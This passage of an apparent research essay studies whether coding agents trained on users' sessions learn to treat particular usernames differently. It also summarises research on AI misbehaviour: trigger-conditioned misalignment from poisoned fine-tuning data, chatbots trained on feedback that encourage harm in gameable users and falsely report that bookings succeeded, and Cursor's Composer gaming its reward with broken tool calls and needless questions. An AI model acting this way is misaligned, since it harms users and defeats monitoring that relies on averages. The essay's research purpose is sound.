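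The right comparison for `jsilva` is another Brazilian-looking username that isn't in the training data. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-room decisions by language models, included a similar control. It replaced a patient's name with another from the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", to separate the effect of the name from that of the stated gender.

### OpenAI's name-swapping study

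The main precedent for swapping users' names is OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), which tested whether the chatbot answered identical requests differently depending on the user's name. The study covered six models and 66 tasks, with names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

The researchers had GPT-4o compare the responses and report only overall patterns, so that they could study millions of real requests without reading private chats. In the example they published, one response was for "John" and the other for "Amanda", and GPT-4o wasn't told which was which. They also had people rate a set of public chats. GPT-4o agreed with these raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes, but less often on racial and ethnic ones.

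OpenAI found no difference in overall quality between groups. In about 0.1% of cases, responses differed in ways that GPT-4o rated as harmful stereotypes. With older models, the rate was up to about 1% in some domains. Most differences were in tone, detail or complexity of language. Stories for users with female-sounding names, for example, had female protagonists more often. OpenAI has since made the test part of its standard evaluations.

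This study measured reactions to groups, which can be mistaken for recognition of individual users. It provides little evidence about recognition itself, because an average over everyone with a female-sounding name would hide worse treatment of one particular user. It does show that name swaps can work on a very large scale.

Later researchers have adapted the method. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) automated it by having one model remove identity cues from a conversation and a fresh copy of the tested model answer the new version. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) kept the response fixed and changed only the race or gender in the prompt. A reward model, which scores responses during training, gave the same response higher scores when the prompt described someone white or male.

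#### Why a changed answer isn't enough

Language models react to small changes of any kind in their input, including ones that don't affect the meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions and found that the model's answer changed 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they reworded a sentence instead. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first result was not good evidence that the model was sensitive to gender in particular.

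They then reanalyzed an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant when compared with rewording, and none of those involved gender. Comparing each effect with the model's normal variation between runs was too lenient. By that standard, 14 of 24 effects seemed real, but 12 of those disappeared when compared with rewording.

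The stricter comparison can still detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues asked two models whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% and 96% of the answers. In another test, models guessed from a biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%. Yet with the larger model, the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with rewording, so a real bias can exist and almost never change the final choice.

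A username test needs a similar baseline, such as changing the folder name `projects` to `code`. The two edits should be about the same size, because the models changed their answers more often when the researchers reworded more of the text. If `mvarga` appears on six lines, the folder name should change on about six lines.

### A full experiment

A developer with access to its own training process could test for recognition in seven steps:

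1. Recruit users who have several hundred sessions each and agree to take part. Randomly choose half of them for the training data and hold out the rest. The two groups should then have similar amounts of public code on average.
2. Add some canary users, the invented users described earlier, and choose each one's favorite language at random. If the model learns these preferences, neither public code nor the sound of the name can explain it.
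3. Save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights, before training on the transcripts and another one afterward.
4. Write tasks that leave the language open, such as a small web server in an empty folder, and tasks with hidden tests that measure quality. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) similarly began by measuring what agents choose when a repository contains no example to follow.
5. Run every task in a fresh container, with no memory or instruction files. Change only the username in paths, the name and email address in git, and any account details that the tool passes to the model.
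6. Run each task with the user's own name, with the name of a similar held-out user, and with the folder-name edit as a baseline.
7. Hide the names and score the results.

The account details in step 5 are easy to overlook. Desai and colleagues mostly avoided Claude Code when testing whether models can name a writer, because in an early run it had quoted the account holder's email address when identifying a text that person had written.

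Using a similar user in step 6 matters because information about one person often helps a model predict others. In *Less Is Personal* (2026), giving a model a profile of the user improved its predictions by 0.041 per token on average. A profile of a different user with matching content still improved them by 0.024, so more than half of the benefit didn't depend on the profile being the right user's.

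Suppose the experiment produces these results, which are invented. Each number is the share of empty-folder projects that the agent starts in the user's favorite language.

| Users | Before: other name | Before: own name | After: other name | After: own name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 10% | 12% | 11% | 31% |
| Held out | 10% | 12% | 11% | 14% |

Let $\Delta$ be the effect of using the person's own name. The estimate of recognition is how much that effect grew for people in the training data, minus how much it grew for held-out people:

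$$R=\left(\Delta^{\text{after}}_{\text{trained}}-\Delta^{\text{before}}_{\text{trained}}\right)-\left(\Delta^{\text{after}}_{\text{held out}}-\Delta^{\text{before}}_{\text{held out}}\right)$$

In this example, $R=(20-2)-(3-2)=17$ percentage points. The 2 points before training could come from public code. The extra point for held-out users could come from something general the model learned, such as which languages people with certain kinds of names tend to use.

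Language is the easiest outcome to interpret because the researchers know in advance which way each user's name should shift it. They don't know this for hidden tests passed, refusals or tone. If the model did 5 points better for half of the users and 5 points worse for the rest, the average effect would be zero. The researchers should also measure how much results vary between usernames, and check whether the same names do well or badly in a second set of runs. For tone, they could have another model rate the replies without seeing the names, as OpenAI did, and check a sample by hand.

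Phrasing needs a separate experiment because rewriting Varga's "pls fix" as "Could you please fix" changes how urgent or skilled she sounds, as well as who she sounds like. Including several strangers who also write "pls" in the held-out group would help separate these effects.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose an agent passes the hidden tests 50% of the time under one username and 55% under another. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of runs they need in each condition is approximately

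$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.25+0.2475)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}560$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
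| 50% and 52% | 9,800 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 |

Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. If the name `mvarga` raised the chance of Lua from 1% to 83%, as in the earlier example with one heavy user, a dozen runs under each name would be enough. A small study can't detect very rare effects, because 1,560 responses would contain only one or two of the harmful stereotypes that OpenAI found at a rate of 0.1%.

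The full experiment also needs more runs than a simple comparison of two names, because the estimate of $R$ combines eight measurements, each with its own random error. Detecting a 5-point effect when the rates are near 50% would take about 6,300 runs for each measurement, or 50,000 in total. Because the researchers assigned users at random, they could skip the earlier checkpoint and compare the two groups only after training. This would take about 12,500 runs in total, but they would lose a check on whether the groups were alike.

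These figures are correct only if every run is independent, but runs with the same username tend to resemble one another. If 52 users have 30 runs each and the correlation between one user's runs is 0.1, the 1,560 runs give about as much information as 400 independent ones, so adding users helps more than adding runs per user.

The developer can measure the choice of language without thousands of runs by reading the model's next-token probabilities at the point where the agent names its first file. These would show a shift toward Lua from 10% to 12%. In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that measures based on probabilities detected moderate effects that counts of changed answers nearly always missed.

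### What outsiders can do

An outsider can swap usernames in the input to a released model and measure whether its behavior changes. Zhong and colleagues did much the same with famous and made-up users in Claude Code. But an outsider doesn't know whose sessions the developer trained on and can't obtain the checkpoint from just before that training. An older released model is a poor substitute because it differs in many other ways. Some providers also don't reveal token probabilities, so an outsider can only count results over many runs, which is expensive.

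Comparing people who allow training on their sessions with people who opt out would help only a little, because people choose this setting themselves. Those who care about privacy probably also publish less code under their usernames.

Outsiders could plant their own canary users by opening accounts, allowing training on their sessions, and using a new name with one unusual language for several months. If the next model clearly linked the name to the language, and the name appeared nowhere else, that would be strong evidence that the model learned the link from those sessions. Finding no link would mean little, because the developer may not have trained on them.

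They could also fine-tune an open-weight model on public sessions from half of the developers in a collection such as SWE-chat, then run every step on that model. This would show whether such training can produce recognition and how many sessions it takes, but not whether any commercial model has learned to recognize its users.

### Asking the model and reading its internal activity

The simplest test is to ask the model whether it recognizes `mvarga`. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings separated Reddit accounts it could identify from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 89%. But in one set of 565 accounts, Opus rated 219 as familiar without having identified them from their comments, and it identified 31 that it hadn't rated as familiar.

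In a coding session, the answer is even harder to interpret. A model that says Varga works on tide gauges may have just learned that from her git history, and one that denies knowing her may have been trained not to reveal personal data. Even an honest answer wouldn't establish whether the model treats her differently, because a model could recognize her without changing its behavior, and Zhong and colleagues found effects of users' names that the models' reasoning hardly ever mentioned.

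Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They can train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict a fact from those numbers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes to predict a user's traits from a chatbot's activations at the end of the phrase "I think the age of this user is", with other traits in place of age. *Language Models Model Us* reports that the best probes were 94% to 98% accurate for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. With 19 real people, accuracy rose from about 55% to 80% as the conversation continued.

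A high score can be misleading if the words of the conversation already give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Each term is the share of the variation that a predictor explains. If the floor is 0.25, the ceiling is 0.75 and the probe scores 0.30, the probe has covered only 10% of the gap. Garg rechecked four well-known probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that the text alone largely explained some of their results.

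Researchers could test for recognition by giving the model only a username and training a probe on the model's activations to predict that person's favorite language. They would train the probe on some users and test it on others, so that it couldn't memorize the answers. The baseline would be how well the spelling of the username alone predicts the language. If the probe beat that baseline only after the model was trained on the transcripts, and only for people in them, that would be good evidence that the model had stored the link between username and language.

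Researchers can ask more open questions with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked one whether a model believed it was in a test or in real use. It put the two options in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. Researchers could ask in the same way whether the model expects the user to write Lua or Python.

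The oracle's answers would need checking. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to verify, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to report particular concepts present in the activations. The oracle is also usually a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines, so it may have stored the same link. If it detects the name `mvarga` in the activations, it could supply "Lua" from its own weights even if the model wasn't using that link.

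Finding Lua in the activations, whether with a probe or an oracle, doesn't prove that it affects the code. Researchers could test whether it does by removing the part of the activations that represents Lua while the model reads the username, and repeating the swap. If the agent still chose Lua more often for `mvarga`, they would have found the wrong cause.

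## Differences copied from a user's earlier sessions

Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate the agent in Mira Varga's old sessions, without rewarding it for pleasing her. If the model has linked those sessions to the name `mvarga`, it may behave as the agent did when the name reappears. That could affect the language it picks for a new project, the quality of its work and any odd habits. Without a direct test on agent transcripts, the closest evidence comes from studies that put information about the user into the prompt or changed a cue that pointed to a group or a topic.

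### Defaults

The simplest prediction is that the model will start a new project in the programming language and layout it associates with the username. This requires that the username appear before anything else determines the language, and that the model has learned the association and acts on it.

In an empty folder, the user's name comes first because it is in the folder's path. A model trained on a thousand of that user's sessions could plausibly have learned to associate the name with what happened in them.

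It is less clear that imitation would teach the right default. If Varga starts every new project by asking for Lua, her request already explains the language, and an ideal learner would gain nothing by linking it to her name. If she doesn't mention a language and the agent writes Python until she objects, imitation teaches the model to start in Python again. The sessions that teach the right default are those in which the agent chose Lua for a reason missing from the transcript, perhaps because the developer removed the memory note containing that instruction.

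In practice, models also learn redundant cues. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, with 85% of those uses in a single dataset of coding problems. Those problems presumably called for code however they were worded. The model still learned to associate formal vocabulary with code, and it sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody asked for. Similarly, `mvarga` could become a cue for Lua even if Varga had always asked for Lua explicitly.

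If a user still wants Lua, a model that defaults to it for her saves her a few words. But if she has a thousand Lua sessions when a new job moves her to Python, and the developer collects a hundred Python sessions before training the next model, about 91% of her sessions will still be in Lua, and the new model may still default to it. She can't remove this default the way she could delete an outdated memory note, because she can't edit the model's weights. A stranger who shares her username could get the same default and would have no way to find out why.

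Defaults can also reinforce themselves. Suppose Varga names a language for half of her new projects, choosing Lua for 60% of those, and accepts whatever the agent picks for the other half. If the agent always picks her likeliest language, Lua's share of her next batch of projects is

$$0.5\times 60\%+0.5\times 100\%=80\%$$

A model trained on that batch would overestimate how much she likes Lua. If the agent instead picked Lua 60% of the time, Lua's share would stay at 60%.

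#### How much a developer's habits help the agent

Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, tested whether an agent does better work when it is given a developer's habits. They supplied those habits as text in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. Their data was 206 replayable sessions by 13 developers from SWE-chat. A language model used about 80% of each developer's sessions to write a skill, a short file of instructions on how that person likes to work. The researchers then replayed the remaining tasks, with one model playing the developer and another scoring the result. They repeated this with five random splits of the sessions, for 210 replays per condition.

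| Skill given to the agent | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 65.3 |
| From the developer's own sessions | 67.6 |
| From another developer's sessions | 67.8 |
| From all developers' sessions together | 68.4 |

A skill written from another developer's sessions helped as much as one written from the developer's own. Only the skill written from many developers' pooled sessions was significantly better than no skill, and leaving the developer's own sessions out of the pool made no difference. All three kinds of skill made the agent run more tests, which may explain most of the gain. Two computer science students judged that about 87% of the claims in the personal skills had at least weak support in the developer's sessions, so those skills weren't simply wrong about people.

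The exception was 12 tasks where the developer had at least six related earlier sessions. On these, the personal skill scored 10.2 points higher than no skill and 8.9 points higher than a stranger's. Huang and colleagues conclude that personalization works when there is enough relevant history. But this analysis used only one of the five splits, and that split may have been unusually favorable to personal skills. They beat strangers' skills by about 3 points on average in that split, but did no better over all five.

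These results don't rule out useful language defaults, because the researchers told the model that wrote the skills not to assume future tasks would use the same languages or frameworks. The tasks also came from existing projects. The splits were random instead of chronological, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a developer's habits change.

### Quality

The more worrying prediction is that a new model will do worse work for people whose earlier sessions used weaker models. A user on a cheap plan might have years of mediocre transcripts, and a model that imitates those transcripts might produce mediocre code whenever that person's username appears.

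A new model could copy these differences only if its developer trains it to imitate weaker models' work. If old transcripts supply only tasks or scores for reinforcement learning, the new model doesn't copy what the old agent wrote. A developer that does train on imitation could have transcripts from a wide mix of models. Anthropic, for example, may keep sessions for five years, and models have improved greatly in less time than that.

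The username also has to indicate which model the person used. Many people switch models as new ones come out, so their names would be linked to a mixture of models. The trained model is most likely to have learned the names of heavy users, who probably pay for the stronger models. Someone who tried a weak model a few times and gave up has too few sessions for the trained model to have learned much about them.

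#### Transcripts that reveal which model wrote them

One objection is that a model can tell good sessions from bad ones by the agent's own behavior, without the username. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared ten coding agents by the order of their actions, such as searching, reading files, editing and running tests. A classifier attributed 85.7% of new runs to the right agent, compared with 11.1% by chance. Its accuracy barely changed on runs from tasks it hadn't seen, so it was recognizing the agents' habits.

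Some of that accuracy comes from the scaffold, the software around a model that determines its tools and procedure. Two of the study's four scaffolds, Agentless and Moatless, were identifiable almost perfectly. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which ran in the same scaffold, were the easiest to confuse. Neighboring model versions would probably be harder to tell apart in one company's records, where most people use the same tool.

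Even perfect identification only partly answers the worry. Suppose half of all sessions come from a weak model and half from a strong one, but 90% of the sessions under one username come from the weak one. During training, the username helps to predict which model is at work only until the agent's behavior reveals it. The most that the name can save over a whole session is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53\text{ bits}$$

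Training puts much less pressure on a model to store a link between a username and quality than to store the link between a username and Haskell, which saved almost 4 bits at a single point in the earlier example.

If the new model did store it, the agents' recognizable habits would not prevent the model from treating the user differently. A new session has no earlier behavior to show which agent to imitate, so the username influences the model's first steps. The model then bases its later steps on those first ones. In 90% of that user's sessions, an ideal imitator would begin like the weak model and continue that way.

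The same ideal imitator would do weak work in half of its sessions with everybody else, and the developer would notice. The developer would have to fix the problem for all users, by dropping the weak sessions, labeling each session with the model that produced it, or adding further training that rewards good work. The prediction therefore holds only if the fix works in general but fails when a particular name appears.

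#### Training only on successful sessions

The most obvious fix is to discard failures. Oderinwale reports that Claude 3 Opus solved 11.7% of a set of real software problems and Claude 4 solved 59.0%, both in the same scaffold. Those rates show roughly what a success filter would do to three users who each contributed a thousand sessions:

| User | Sessions kept | Share of kept sessions from the weaker model |
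|---|---|---|
| Used only the weaker model | 117 | 100% |
| Used it for 90% of sessions | 164 | 64% |
| Used only the stronger model | 590 | 0% |

Filtering cuts the weaker model's share of the three users' sessions from 63% to about 25%. But all of the first user's remaining sessions come from the weaker model, so the data still links that user to that model. The link is harder to learn, because far fewer sessions support it, and the model being trained now copies successful sessions.

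A successful session can still contain poor habits, and models can pick these up by imitation. Claude 3 Opus made at least two searches or file reads before its first edit in only 19% of all its runs, while Claude 4 did so in every run. Another agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, was trained on runs by Claude 3.7, and the difference between their mixes of actions was about half the typical difference between two models. This shows that training on transcripts copies a way of working, but because the agent had only one teacher, it doesn't show that a model would copy different teachers for different users.

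#### Fixes that fail when a cue appears

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that a model can behave badly only when a prompt contains a cue related to its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were safe. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

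In a second experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with normal helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure examples, the rate rose to 25%. With GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, adding up to 10,000 examples of good behavior after the bad ones did not remove the problem.

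The cues in these experiments were a topic and a format. A username that appeared only in bad sessions could in principle work the same way, but one user's sessions would make up a share of the data thousands of times smaller than the fish recipes did. Weak code is also less distinctive than poison, and any user probably had a few sessions that went well. So the experiments suggest that a fix could fail for one name, but they don't make this likely for a typical user.

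### Lower quality for groups and topics

Researchers have measured differences in the quality of released models' responses, but the cues they tested were groups and topics rather than individual users. These tests don't show whether the models learned the differences by imitation or in some other way.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. The biographies indicated the user's group, defined by education, country and command of English. Anthropic's Claude Opus of that time answered 95.6% of science questions correctly without a biography. It scored 91.7% when the biography described a less educated American, 69.3% for a less educated Iranian and 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian, so nationality alone mattered little. Refusals, which counted as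 failures, caused some of the gap. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in the same test.

A few of Claude's answers copied the broken English or rural dialect of the biographies. This looks like imitation of the kind of person in the prompt, although the researchers also suggest other causes, such as human raters who preferred answers that matched their own mistaken beliefs. They acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures. One opened by saying the user hadn't had "much schoolin'", a far stronger cue than a username.

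Two studies from 2026 found smaller effects. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested the group cue on programming in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*. They described the user as one of 18 people who differed in nationality, gender and experience, and collected more than 35,000 programs. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of correct programs fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt. With OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, it rose by 3.4% to 5.7% for all 18.

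GPT-OSS-120B improved with all 18 descriptions, which suggests that it was reacting to having any description at all. Comparing the results with those from a neutral prompt can't separate that from a reaction to the group described, the same problem Yang and colleagues found in medical studies. Security flaws showed no consistent pattern, and differences in style were negligible. Both models date from 2025, so the study is a newer test of the question but doesn't cover the latest models.

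Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used a group's writing style as the cue. They translated real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency and gave 5,000 of the results to 34 open-weight models. All the prompts were for writing tasks, such as drafting a message or summarizing an argument. They rated each prompt from 1 to 4 on qualities such as spelling and vocabulary. Each extra point on a quality was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points.

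The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but they tended to match poor organization and limited vocabulary. Imitation would produce this kind of mirroring. However, the prompts were rated partly on how fully they developed their ideas, and a vague request gives any model less to work with. Part of the loss in quality may therefore have nothing to do with who the writer seems to be.

#### Politically sensitive terms

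The best-known result on code concerns political topics. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on 50 programming tasks. CrowdStrike added 121 combinations of phrases about who the code was for and ran each version of each task five times. A language model judged how secure the code was, and 91% of the time it agreed with a human on whether code was vulnerable.

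When the prompt had no added phrase, 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote had security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe flaws. The model also refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. With 250 programs per combination, the increase is only two to three times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. A few of the 121 combinations would probably show increases about that large by chance. CrowdStrike reports significant effects for several related terms, including Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, which makes chance alone a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't describe any correction for testing so many phrases.

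The company doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training gave these terms negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. If so, a cue can lower the quality of a model's work even if the training data never pairs that cue with bad code. A username could in principle pick up negative associations too, but `mvarga` appears in far less text than "Tibet".

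No one appears to have published a replication of the code result on a 2026 model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest, but it examined DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions, not its code. On 100 questions about topics sensitive in China, the model's answers differed clearly from those of mostly Western models, but a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show this difference. How a provider deploys a model may therefore matter, which is another reason not to assume that the code result holds everywhere.

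### Quirks

A model could also learn habits that appear only for certain users and are neither better nor worse. It might write long comments for one user, skip the plan for another, and keep suggesting a testing tool that a third liked in 2025. If this were common, users could give different but accurate descriptions of the same model.

The prediction depends on models turning incidental features of their training data into triggers, and there is good evidence that they do. Murray and colleagues found that 23% of the prompts in one of Tülu 3's math datasets contained LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers used a Python algebra tool that the released model couldn't run. Adding LaTeX to unrelated math problems made the model use the tool 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the tool's output. Later reinforcement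 learning on math problems did not remove this behavior.

Whether a username could be such a trigger depends partly on how little data a model needs to learn one. Tülu 3 learned who made it from only 220 of 940,000 prompts, or about one in 4,300, and then sometimes credited its makers with other companies' models too. A heavy user with a thousand sessions among ten million would still supply one in 10,000, a little under half that share. But those 220 prompts all taught the same simple fact, and little else in the data contradicted it. A user's sessions vary a great deal, and the model also trains on millions of others that show how agents normally behave.

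A model is therefore more likely to learn quirks tied to groups than to individuals. If eight people on Varga's team begin their sessions with the same template, the template appears in eight times as many sessions as any one of their names. The model may attach a quirk to the template, the project or the language, and all eight would then see it. Murray and colleagues found a similar trigger by rewording logic questions in the style of one of Tülu 3's training datasets. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while another model barely changed.

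How misleading one person's experience would be depends on how much the model's performance varies between users. If $\sigma$ is the typical difference between one user's true success rate and the average, $p$ is the average success rate and $n$ is the number of tasks that person tries, the typical error in judging the model from that person's results is

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the average success rate is 70% and users typically differ from it by 5 percentage points. After a thousand tasks, Varga's results would reliably estimate how well the model works for her, but as an estimate of the average across all users, they would typically be off by 5.2 points. More tasks from her could never bring that error below 5 points. A hundred tasks from each of ten users would reduce it to 2.1.

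Nobody has measured how much recognition contributes to the differences in users' results. Projects, instruction files, prompts and luck already cause such differences, and recognition may add very little. Huang and colleagues found that task scores were almost the same with a developer's own skill as with a stranger's, so even habits spelled out in the prompt usually had little effect on success.

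Developers' own tests could easily miss such quirks. Benchmarks often run in containers, where file paths contain no real user's name, so they measure how the model behaves with unfamiliar users. In Dubiński and colleagues' fish-recipe experiment, the standard questions similarly missed the quirk because they never mentioned the sea.

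## Differences learned from users' reactions

When reinforcement learning scores a model by users' reactions, different users can reward different things, and a model that sees usernames can learn what each user rewards. No published study appears to have tested this with usernames in coding sessions. The closest experiment used simulated chatbot users, and one company has described how it trains a coding model on live reactions.

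### Why treating users differently can score higher

Suppose Mira Varga and another programmer, Tom Lind, both sometimes propose a fix that won't work. The agent can agree and write the fix, or it can point out the mistake. Varga wants to hear about mistakes, while Lind dislikes being contradicted. The table gives made-up probabilities that each programmer approves of each reply.

| User | Agent agrees | Agent corrects |
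|---|---|---|
| Varga | 20% | 90% |
| Lind | 80% | 30% |

If Varga and Lind have the same number of sessions and the model can't tell them apart, always correcting earns approval 60% of the time and always agreeing earns it 50%, so training favors correcting both. A model that can tell them apart does better by correcting Varga and agreeing with Lind, earning approval 85% of the time, but Lind ends up with more broken code. This is identity-conditional behavior, because whether the agent corrects or agrees depends only on the username.

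In general, the highest-scoring action for a set of cues $c$ is

$$a^*(c)=\arg\max_a\sum_u p(u\mid c)\;r_u(a)$$

Here $r_u(a)$ is the average reward that user $u$ gives to action $a$, and $p(u\mid c)$ is the probability that the cues $c$ come from that user. The cues don't have to be reliable. If they point to the right user with probability $q$, following them earns approval with probability $0.85q+0.25(1-q)$, which is more than 60% when $q$ is above about 58%. So with only two users, a habit such as writing "pls" might be enough.

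The formula gives the best possible policy, but training may never find it. Among a million users, learning to agree with Lind would raise approval by 50 percentage points in his sessions but by only 0.00005 points overall. The example also assumes that Lind reacts before he discovers that the fix doesn't work. If he runs the tests a minute later and complains, agreeing with him would no longer raise approval.

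### A model that learned to target 2% of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the reactions of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight Meta model that had already gone through safety training. In their therapy setting, a user describes a temptation, such as gambling, smoking or theft, and the chatbot replies once. Another copy of the same model plays the user and rates the reply from 1 to 10.

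The researchers trained the model in rounds until the ratings stopped rising. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model and treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Unlike some other methods, it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the feedback that companies get from users.

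When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage harmful behavior. In one example, a pharmacist was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The chatbot praised the plan and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

The researchers then had most users reward sound advice, while a minority were "gameable", meaning that they gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The main results also held for Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

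The model in this experiment responded to traits described in the prompt and didn't recognize individual people. Each prompt contained a profile of the user, laid out like a chatbot's memory, and the gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model would have treated a new user with the same traits the same way.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether the model needed such an obvious description. In these follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable.

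| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| Favorite color: red for gameable users, blue for others | The model learned to target them faster than with the "gullible" profiles |
| No profile, and only subtle hints in the messages | It struggled after one message but had no trouble after two |
| Nothing in the opening message | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |

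The color experiment is the closest analogue to learning from a username. The model could read the color in the prompt, but it could learn only from training that red meant the user rewarded encouragement. Similarly, a coding model could read the username `tlind` in a file path and learn from training that agreeing with that user earns higher rewards. But half of all users shared the color red, while a single username may appear in only a tiny share of sessions.

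#### Safeguards that partly failed

The researchers first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model's scores on those tests were no different from the original model's, even without the added safety data.

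The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy setting, the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the filter had let through. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. It learned to tell users falsely that the booking had succeeded when trained without a filter, and to talk them out of booking when trained with one.

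*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) found that current models differ widely in how they treat vulnerable people. It measured how often 15 models pushed users under five test conditions. Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate ranged from 7.9% to 89.0% across these conditions, while GPT-6.1 Sol's never exceeded 2.1%. The study tested finished models, so these figures don't show whether user feedback caused the behavior.

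Targeting is a particular risk when the reward comes from users, because a user's session contains plenty of information about the person who will react to the answer. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what pleases annotators on average.

### Cursor's training on live reactions

Cursor, the code-editor company, trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version if the company's tests show no significant regressions.

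In a comparison on live users, this training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These are small average gains, and the post doesn't report how they varied between users.

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores:

- **Broken tool calls.** Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model had written an invalid tool call. Composer learned to write one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
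- **Unnecessary questions.** Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so code it didn't write couldn't lower the score. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely to be caught with real users, because people who need working code will object. This is convincing for tricks that affect everyone. But Cursor caught the second trick, asking needless questions, by monitoring how often the model made edits across all users, and that average would hardly change if the model asked such questions of only a few.

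The company is also exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations or types of work. It could do this openly, for example by training a separate version for each customer. A shared model might also learn an organization's preferences from its project names and code. An organization with 500 programmers provides far more reactions than any one of them, so a model is more likely to learn what the organization rewards than what Varga rewards.

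### Whether large batches average users out

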